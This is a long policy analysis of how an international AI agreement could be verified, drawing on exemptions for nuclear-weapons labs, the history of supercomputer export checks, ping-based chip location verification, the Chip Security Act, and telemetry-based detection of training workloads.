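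NNSA, the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, has since brought AI closer to weapons design. In June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories designed it on El Capitan and Venado with a commercial frontier model. Williams presents the project as a model for developing future systems faster, and so has an interest in making it sound successful. But the account does establish that El Capitan, NNSA's leading simulation machine, is also used for AI-assisted design.

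This work is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to use AI in research. Seven of the 26 challenges that the Department of Energy has published for it concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. They include searching decades of classified test results for things that scientists missed. If the 1998 study was right about the value of test data, countries with long testing records may also gain the most from this kind of AI.

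The examples so far mostly involve running models that companies have already trained, but the government also wants to train its own. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* promises frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and NNSA, and tuning a model normally means changing its weights. In a request to industry, NNSA asked about developing AI in classified settings and described a goal of "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". Depending on how an agreement defined its terms, this could be the kind of work it was meant to restrict.

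Los Alamos is replacing its machines with two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will both use Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Mission will run only classified work, and Vision will be open to unclassified research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expects the two to have similar AI capabilities. Each can run different workloads for several groups of users at once, so a label such as "weapons simulation" may not describe what the whole machine is doing. The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due in late 2026, with full deployment of both machines in 2027 and 2028, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

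### The case for exempting classified sites

A verifier looking only for AI still has to check work that an operator declares as something else, because the declaration could be false. For a climate model, the operator could give inspectors the program and let them rerun part of it. No government would do that with a warhead simulation, so nuclear-armed states would almost certainly ask to exempt their classified computers.

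They would have serious arguments for an exemption. The program and its inputs describe how to build a thermonuclear weapon, and the results may reveal faults in weapons already in service. Showing them to international inspectors could spread the knowledge that the NPT exists to contain. The treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and some inspectors would presumably come from countries without them. The United States also relies on simulation to certify its warheads without exploding any. If inspection made that work impossible, the pressure to resume testing would grow. Exemptions also have precedents in nuclear safeguards, which leave out most of the uranium in nuclear-armed states and make special arrangements for submarine fuel.

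Supporters of an exemption could add that it would cover a tiny share of the world's computing power. At its mixed-precision benchmark speed, El Capitan is as fast as about 42,000 of the chips in the earlier training example. If those are H100s, it has less than 0.3% of the computing power of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

### What an exemption would cost

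A small share of the world's chips can still be enough for a violation. At the same benchmark speed, El Capitan could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days. If an agreement prohibited unapproved training runs of that size, exempting El Capitan would allow its operator to complete about five a year if the laboratory gave up all its other work. The laboratory would be unlikely to do that for long, but a government might do it once if it considered a secret model important enough.

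An exemption for a site would also cover more computing power as the site's equipment improved. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, Venado's 2,560 chips would need about three years for the same run. Los Alamos expects each Rubin accelerator to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's chips. The same number of Rubin chips would match about 31,000 of the old ones, more than the 29,000 in the example. The gain in training may be smaller, since makers often quote AI performance at very low precision. Even so, a site whose machine is too small to matter when diplomats sign an agreement may have a large enough one a few years later.

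The boundary of a classified site is also becoming harder to draw. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it and Amazon Web Services had set up a cloud computing environment for secret nuclear weapons data. If an exemption applied wherever such data was processed, it could extend to equipment that a commercial cloud company supplies or operates. Other parties would expect the same treatment for their own military computing and would decide for themselves what counted as classified. China would then keep American inspectors away from its weapons computers, just as the United States would keep Chinese inspectors away from El Capitan.

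Negotiators could limit the damage by exempting a fixed amount of computing power instead of a place. Inspectors would count the accelerators entering and leaving the site, without examining what they computed. If the aim were to make a secret run of 10^26 FLOP take at least a year, the cap would be about 8,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example:

10^26 FLOP / (31.5 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 8,000

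The cap would have to apply to all of a country's exempt sites combined, because otherwise the country could split a large training run among them. It would have to limit performance as well as the number of chips, and fall if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Another option would be to limit exempt sites to hardware that is poor at AI, such as CPUs with slow low-precision arithmetic. That would have been easier to accept when weapons laboratories ran only simulations, but now they want AI as well. El Capitan alone has about five times as many chips as the 8,000-chip cap would allow.

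## What happened when governments tried to check how exported supercomputers were used?

Starting in the 1980s, the United States let some foreign customers buy supercomputers on the condition that they use them only for declared, peaceful purposes. Buyers said they would use the machines for weather forecasting or environmental research, and American officials then had to check whether they did. This arrangement is the closest precedent for a declared-use agreement on AI chips.

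### A Cray for the monsoon

The American company Cray Research introduced its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and by the early 1980s Japanese companies could build them too. Johnston (1998) recounts in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the American and Japanese governments negotiated an arrangement in 1984 to control exports to other countries. On the American side, it consisted of informal guidelines and negotiations between manufacturers and a working group led by the Commerce Department. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the arrangement barred sales to anyone known to be developing weapons.

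Johnston judges that these controls worked until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers depended on the maker for support, so acquiring and running one in secret was hard. That made the machines easy to track, but it does not prove that officials knew what the machines were computing.

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. American officials worried that India might also use it to design nuclear weapons or break codes, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. They wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that these conditions would infringe its sovereignty,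 and by December 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped both.

The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14, for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The weaker machine was also a safeguard, because India could do less with it if it broke its promises.

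Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray* that the United States also barred India from using the Cray for space or nuclear research, and kept it under direct American security at a forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994. They do not describe what the Americans did there, so it is unclear whether anyone examined the programs or only guarded the machine.

India's nuclear and defence researchers, who were barred from using the Cray, built their own supercomputers. A later Cray sale to India collapsed in 1993 after years of review. According to Johnston, exporters complained that the delay had created a competitor, while supporters of the controls believed the delay had set back India's secret weapons work.

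### What buyers promised

The buyer signed a security safeguard plan, which set out the conditions of the sale. The Commerce Department wrote in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* that the plans were meant to ensure exported machines were used for peaceful purposes. They could include much of what someone inspecting AI chips would want today. According to GAO, a plan could limit who had access to the computer and require someone to inspect its logs and outputs. It could also require the buyer to accept remote electronic monitoring, or short-notice visits by American officials or the exporter's staff to review the programs on the machine.

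Remote users received extra attention because they could misuse a computer from another city or country. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the early 2000s, required applicants to identify any remote users, their locations and how much access they would have. Remote users who could run any program might have to accept additional terms, usually signed by someone at their own site. If a large company's staff could run only certain business software, one signature from the company was enough.

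For military buyers, universities and very powerful machines, the buyer's government would usually have to certify the plan too. The buyer took the signed plan to its own government, which passed it to the American embassy. Exporters could help with the process but could not handle the document.

All these terms depended on someone enforcing them. Many machines also had no safeguard plan, because they were slow enough to export without a licence.

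### Environmental science in Chelyabinsk

In 1996 the Clinton administration began letting exporters sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (a measure of theoretical speed) without a licence to civilian customers in 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters, rather than the government, decided whether a customer was civilian. Commerce's licence approvals for all destinations fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military customers, particularly in China.

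Russia's nuclear ministry had already shown why declarations needed checking. It said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modelling. Then in September 1996 its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US energy secretary that one of them would "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The administration rejected the sales in October. The Commerce Department said it could not get enough information from the buyer and the Russian government to ensure lawful use.

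Four months later Mikhailov announced that the ministry had bought several computers anyway, from the American company Silicon Graphics, for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. The company had not obtained a licence. Johnston reports that the company's head said Russian officials had described the purpose as "environmental science". The company also said it had not recognised the laboratory, which used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. But a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives.

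IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia illegally sent 17 computers to another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. According to GAO, the subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who put the number of computers at 16, write that the United States first insisted on getting them back. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in 1999 in Sarov, the town where the laboratory is located. The settlement addressed concerns about the computers' use only by changing their location and who ran them.

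The Silicon Graphics case came to light because a minister, Mikhailov, talked to the press about it. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for stricter controls, told Congress that the government probably would not have known if Mikhailov had not boasted.

### What inspectors did

Congress responded with a law, in force from 18 November 1997, that required exporters to give notice of planned sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to any of the 50 countries. The law also required Commerce to visit every such machine after delivery. Embassy staff or teams of about two agents carried out these end-use checks, and each team spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. GAO reported in 1999 that the teams had made two trips to Russia and one each to Israel, Egypt and India in fiscal year 1998.

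Under Commerce's guidelines, officials were to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and judge whether the use matched the declaration. One suggested clue was security that seemed too strict for a commercial building. But GAO had found in 1998 that the visits established only that a computer was physically present. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories said that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the visiting officials could not tell, partly because they had no specialised computer training.

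The stronger powers in the safeguard plans went unused. Commerce officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. The officials considered monitoring the plans to be ultimately the exporter's responsibility, although exporters had a commercial interest in keeping their customers.

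GAO also counted the checks for the law's first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce reported that all 104 checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of export. Another check found that two computers sent to a distributor had possibly ended up with a military user, but it did not establish what they were computing. Commerce opened an investigation and counted this check as unfinished, so it was not included in the 104.

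The value of 104 favourable results depends on how often a visit would reveal misuse. Suppose that officials had chosen the machines at random. To be 95% confident that the true share of misused machines is below some limit, one solves:

(1 − detection rate × share misused)^104 = 0.05

The limit would be about 3% if every visit to a misused computer revealed the misuse, and about 28% if only one in ten did. The Energy Department officials' comments suggest that visits would rarely, perhaps almost never, have revealed hidden use. If so, the favourable results provide almost no evidence about how the computers were used.

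### China's terms

Almost half of the 390 computers went to China, which had refused all visits until June 1998, citing sovereignty. Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials do checks on their territory either, but they did the checks themselves and sent the results to the US government.

In June 1998 China agreed to allow visits, under an arrangement that was not legally binding. GAO described its terms to the Senate in 2000:

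- China treated American requests for a check as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
- American diplomats could attend only if China invited them.
- China decided when a check took place, and whether to allow one at all.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

A buyer who knew these terms could do only the declared work for six months and then start on something else. Even during those six months, the buyer might have plenty of warning of any check. The terms gave Americans little chance of seeing anything China wanted to hide.

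The arrangement also left out most of the machines already sold. Of the 190 unchecked computers in China, 105 had arrived before it took effect. Another 82 came later but lacked a Chinese government certificate naming the user, which American rules did not yet require. Checks on the other three were pending. Commerce told GAO that trying to visit the older or uncertified machines would be futile and a poor use of its staff. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Commerce began requiring the certificates in 1999 but had a backlog of about 700 checks by January 2002. They also cite an official's testimony that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

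### Tags, recorders and approved programs

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of technology to China. In its public report of May 1999, the committee recommended a law requiring open checks on how China used American supercomputers, with tighter export limits if China did not cooperate. The Clinton administration agreed that the United States needed to see how the machines were used. But it argued that no country would accept unannounced visits and that visiting every site would be wasteful, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount.

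The Cox committee, drawing on earlier studies, also described technical alternatives to visits. One was to attach an electronic tag to the equipment that would find its position by satellite and report it over an encrypted link. With suitable sensors, the tag might also report activity. For example, a tag on a machine tool could reveal that the tool had made parts resembling aircraft components. Every seller would have to use tags, because otherwise customers would buy from one that did not.

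Other proposals were specific to computers:

- an operating system that would run only approved programs
- a cheap recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would keep a permanent log of what the computer did
- software that would stop working unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times
- programs that would search huge activity logs for the few events worth an expert's time

Limiting a supercomputer to approved programs would suit a weather centre that ran the same model every day, but not a university whose researchers wrote new code every week. The black box is a precursor of Shavit's proposal that AI chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. The update requirement would let the seller punish a buyer who refused inspection, but would not reveal what the buyer was doing.

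Engineers had most of these safeguards in advanced development by 1994. Five years later, nobody had shown that they were cheap, sensitive enough to catch most misuse, and hard for a determined user to defeat. The log-searching programs looked most promising, and they would also have eased the shortage of experts, though only if the logs were genuine.

### The rising threshold

As computers got faster, the government kept raising the speed at which exporters needed a licence. In 1992 it had defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS. The later limits for civilian customers in China and Russia were as follows, according to GAO and to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

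| Announced or in force | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose about 27-fold in six years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough that many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule. Each increase also made earlier inspections look less worthwhile, and the backlog of 700 checks included machines that were no longer advanced enough to control.

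Buyers could also link small computers together. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, so 18 of them added up to more than 7,000. A cluster handles some problems much less efficiently than a single fast machine, however. In December 2000 GAO called the export controls ineffective because they covered individual machines and could not stop countries from combining many uncontrolled ones. An AI agreement could avoid that particular mistake by setting its limits for whole clusters.

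Buyers might also upgrade a machine after delivery. Johnston cites reports from 1997 that China had bought computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit, and added circuit boards to make them faster. But when GAO asked American agencies about such cases in 1998, they offered no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded machines in breach of the rules.

The administration said it had to raise the limits because computers at the old limits had become too common to control. GAO agreed that powerful computers were becoming easier to get, but found that officials had relied on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce next, not on actual sales. In March 2001 GAO concluded that the government had not adequately justified the latest increase. It is therefore unclear how much the government loosened the controls because technology had made them unworkable, and how much it did so to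 help exporters.

### Was checking use impossible, or only expensive?

One could conclude from this history that nobody can verify how a general-purpose computer is used. Experts at the weapons laboratories, who knew better than most what a weapons program looks like, thought concealment was easy. Russian officials had lied about the purpose of their machines, or at least omitted an important part of it. Commerce predicted in 1999 that even the basic visits would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper, though it gave GAO no analysis to support this.

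American officials made little effort to verify how exported supercomputers were used. GAO said they could do so by steps such as reviewing a computer's internal data, but that this would be "costly and intrusive" and require sophisticated analysis by experts. The Commerce Department sent officials without computer training, made no surprise visits and had stopped reading logs. Poor results were to be expected from such limited checks, so they don't show whether a better effort would have worked.

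Checking the computers need not have required an enormous staff. Two specialists spending two weeks on each of the 390 computers would have taken 1,560 person-weeks, or about 33 people working full time for a year. They would have needed access to records from before and after their visit, since a user could easily avoid prohibited uses for two weeks.

Getting buyers to accept intrusive inspections was the harder part, and a larger budget would not have changed that. India had rejected surprise inspections even though it badly wanted a Cray, and China would not let Americans attend a check without an invitation. The United States could have refused to sell computers to customers who would not allow inspections, but it would have lost business and pushed some buyers to build their own, as India did.

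GAO's finding supports only part of the case that verification was affordable. GAO said experts could establish how a computer was being used, but it did not estimate the cost or test their methods against a user trying to deceive them. An expert reading logs might have recognised a warhead simulation with a misleading name, or might have found only what the user chose to leave on the machine. No one tested this on the exported supercomputers, so their history is much better evidence of what governments were willing to pay and accept than of what a determined inspector could have found.

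## How well can a chip's location be verified, and what does that leave unknown?

American officials who visited exported supercomputers usually confirmed only that the machine was there. A government could confirm the same about an AI chip without a visit, by timing the chip's reply to a message sent over the internet. Congress is considering a bill that could make such checks a condition of exporting advanced chips, mainly to catch smugglers who take them to China.

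### Turning a delay into a distance

The manufacturer first stores a private key in the chip. This is a secret number with which the chip can sign messages. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. Ping-based location verification then has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
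2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds a signal can cover at most 2,000 km there and back, so a chip that replies in that time is within 1,000 km of the server:

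200 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km

Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot replay an old reply from somewhere else. Forwarding the challenge does not work either. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leaves a computer behind to pass messages on. The challenge and the reply must each travel about 2,500 km further, which adds at least 25 milliseconds to the round trip.

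An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot speed up the signal in the fibre to make it seem nearer. However, the operator might have a private radio link, which would be faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use this higher speed to calculate the chip's maximum distance.

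### More servers and slow networks

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip whose owner says it is in Malaysia. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light, the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the server. It therefore cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km from Singapore. But it could be in Jakarta, about 900 km away, so the reply time does not show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia.

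A second server narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers 1,500 km apart each receive a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of both. Circles of that radius around the two servers overlap by about 450,000 square km, compared with 3.1 million for one circle. A single server near the chip can narrow the area further, because a reply in 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km, an area of about 126,000 square km.

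Real replies take longer than these distances require, because cables take detours, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. This makes the result less precise but still correct, since the chip is somewhere inside the larger circle. The verifier can send many challenges and use only the fastest reply, because network problems can slow a signal but never speed it up.

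The verifier can get a more precise answer by using typical delays to estimate where the chip is, instead of only where it could be. Researchers have achieved a median error of less than 100 km this way, which would often be enough to identify the country, though not near a border such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia. But an operator can distort the estimate by delaying replies to some servers more than others. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a proposal for proving the location of internet addresses, notes that traditional methods focus on reducing noise and are very vulnerable to deliberate interference. The proposal combines signed messages with calculations that tolerate some dishonest participants.

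A fast reply is much better evidence than a slow one, because a slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or from one in its declared location on a congested network. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining an ordinary ping with the signed exchange so that the verifier can allow for congestion at that moment. That might reduce false alarms, but a smuggler could delay the ordinary ping to get a larger allowance.

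### Stolen keys and silent chips

The calculation locates whatever holds the private key, which may not be the chip. If smugglers extract the key, they can install it in a cheap computer in the approved country, and that computer will give correct, fast replies while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this the main security problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. They assume the cheater is a well-resourced state. A smuggler who sells chips for profit may find the same attack too expensive or too slow, particularly if every chip has a different key.

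In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A verifier would need similar accuracy across millions of chips, where even a low error rate would produce many false matches.

Chips could also regularly confirm that they are still together, as an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes. A thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection, but the messages between the chips would not show where the group was.

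Some chips will not reply to a location check. They may be in China, but they may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no internet connection. For instance, Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, so an outside server could not ping Venado's chips even if they had never left the building.

### CSET's comparison of methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment of location verification, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The assessment judges each method on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Repeatability matters because someone can move a chip the day after a check. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

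| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector goes to the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The device calculates its position from satellite signals | No |
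| Network topology | The verifier infers the position from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Pings | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, an owner can stage a video tour or use AI to fake one, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

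CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". The researchers compared the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspection, by simulating the cost of each and the number of smuggled chips it would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Pings detected at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as inspection in every scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as exports grow, because the same servers can check more chips, whereas inspectors have to make more trips. But nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how often they would defeat a ping system, so the result depends on whether the scenarios covered the real conditions.

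CSET's researchers believe that even the preferred method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Some concern who would run the system. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, so each seller could leave the reporting to someone else. CSET therefore wants a single organisation to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

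CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but most alerts could be false. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips, and that the system flags 80% of the smuggled chips and 2% of the others. It would produce 8,000 correct alerts and 19,800 false ones, so about 71% of its alerts would be false. Investigators could resolve many false alerts at once, since chips in the same building tend to have the same network problems, but they would still need other evidence before accusing anyone.

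### Sending an inspector

A visit can provide that evidence. Inspectors can read serial numbers, and they do not have to see every chip. Suppose that an operator has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who picks 30 at random from the list and asks to see them has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the operator cannot fake serial numbers or borrow the missing chips back. Surprise therefore matters, as it did for the supercomputers. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras after the first count to check that the chips stay in the data centre. They think inspections are low-tech enough to start immediately, whereas location checks on the chips probably need better chip security first.

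Inspectors need permission to enter, and they may see more than the operator wants to show them. A ping can reveal only the general area where a chip is. CSET recommends using pings routinely and sending inspectors to investigate the leads they produce. IAPS would also reserve visits for high-risk exports, because visits are expensive.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of the House introduced a version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This requirement would help verify workloads only when an exporter happened to learn how a customer was using its chips.

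The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's critique, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Options include pings and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator might know when to have its chips in place.

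The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

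Foster's account is weak evidence by itself because it is a supporter's recollection of a private conversation. There are better reasons to think location checks may be feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100s, so the basic method works on existing chips. But a demonstration does not show that it would work on millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it, and the industry association could fairly call that untested. The committee's bill also lets Commerce choose site audits instead, which need no new technology.

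Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, can indicate which country a chip is in. The company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion". Using only indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China had obtained legally or made itself.

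By the end of November Nvidia had changed its policy and would require AI cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location of its processors, according to Tribuna's *Nvidia rastreará la ubicación de sus chips de IA* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* describes the requirement more narrowly, as applying to certain foreign clients. Compared with Foster's account, the decision is stronger evidence that Nvidia can check where cooperative customers keep their chips, but it does not show that the software would detect a customer who had tampered with it.

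The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Congress has not yet passed the measures. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a valid licence before an advanced GPU could connect.

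### When every chip is in the right place

Location checks would still be useful under an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips as the first step towards checking for large training runs, because a verifier cannot account for chips it does not know about. But supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act agree that pings do not reveal workloads. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents this as a protection for customers, since nobody could use the system to see their models, data or computations. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location does not show whether a GPU in Singapore is running cloud services for an American company or belongs to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

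As in the Malaysian case, even perfect proof of every chip's location would not show who was using it remotely. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). American officials also suspect the company of smuggling, but the servers it rented out abroad could have passed every location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The November rule restricts such rentals outside the United States, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

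The verifier also wouldn't know what the chips were running. A chip signs a random number the same way whether it is training a model or simulating the weather. A map of chips could make a large training run look less likely than it is. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread a run over several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Six such sites would have slightly more than the 29,000 chips in the earlier example, but each would look too small for the run on its own.

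An operator can also send the results of a computation abroad without moving the chips. At one byte per weight, the finished 500-billion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. Copying it to another country over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about seven minutes, and no check of the chips' location would detect the transfer.

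## What do power, temperature and memory readings reveal about a workload?

AI chips constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and operators use these readings, called telemetry, to spot faults. The readings contain no weights, code or user data. If they differed reliably between training and other work, an operator could share them without revealing much of value, and a verifier would learn something about the workload as well as the chip's location.

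### Why workloads leave different traces

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors are switching. Multiplying large matrices keeps the arithmetic circuits busy and the power high. When those circuits have to wait for data from memory or from another chip, the power falls.

Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. The two passes are heavy on arithmetic. The update does little arithmetic on each weight but has to fetch and store them all, so memory speed limits it and the chip briefly draws less power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The dip during the update was the clearest sign of training.

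In a large training run, the chips also have to exchange results before each update, and they draw less power while they do. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the whole cycle at about a second. The high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power then drops by about 30%. Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up, and a meter on the whole building can detect them.

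Inference has two phases, which produce different readings. While reading a prompt (prefill), the chip processes many tokens at once, much as it does in the forward pass of training. While generating an answer (decode), it produces one token at a time for each user and spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Users send requests at irregular times, so readings from a chip that serves many users usually have no regular pattern.

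Training also usually fills more memory than running the same model does, because it has to store intermediate results and the planned change to each weight. It tends to take up that memory early in the run and then hold it.

However, a single snapshot often doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or only running one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 ways of running models on an Nvidia H100 without training them. In 101 of them (35%), the amount of arithmetic per byte of data fetched fell within the range for training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

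### A classifier built on nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second through Nvidia's standard monitoring software:

- how busy the chip was, and how busy its memory was
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over the chip's connection to its host computer

The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers tried to disguise the training in 421 of them. Another 352 were inference runs. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

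They cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each, including the average power, how much it varied, and how closely each reading matched the one a few seconds earlier. A program called a random forest then classified each window by combining the results of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The software derives these questions from labelled examples.

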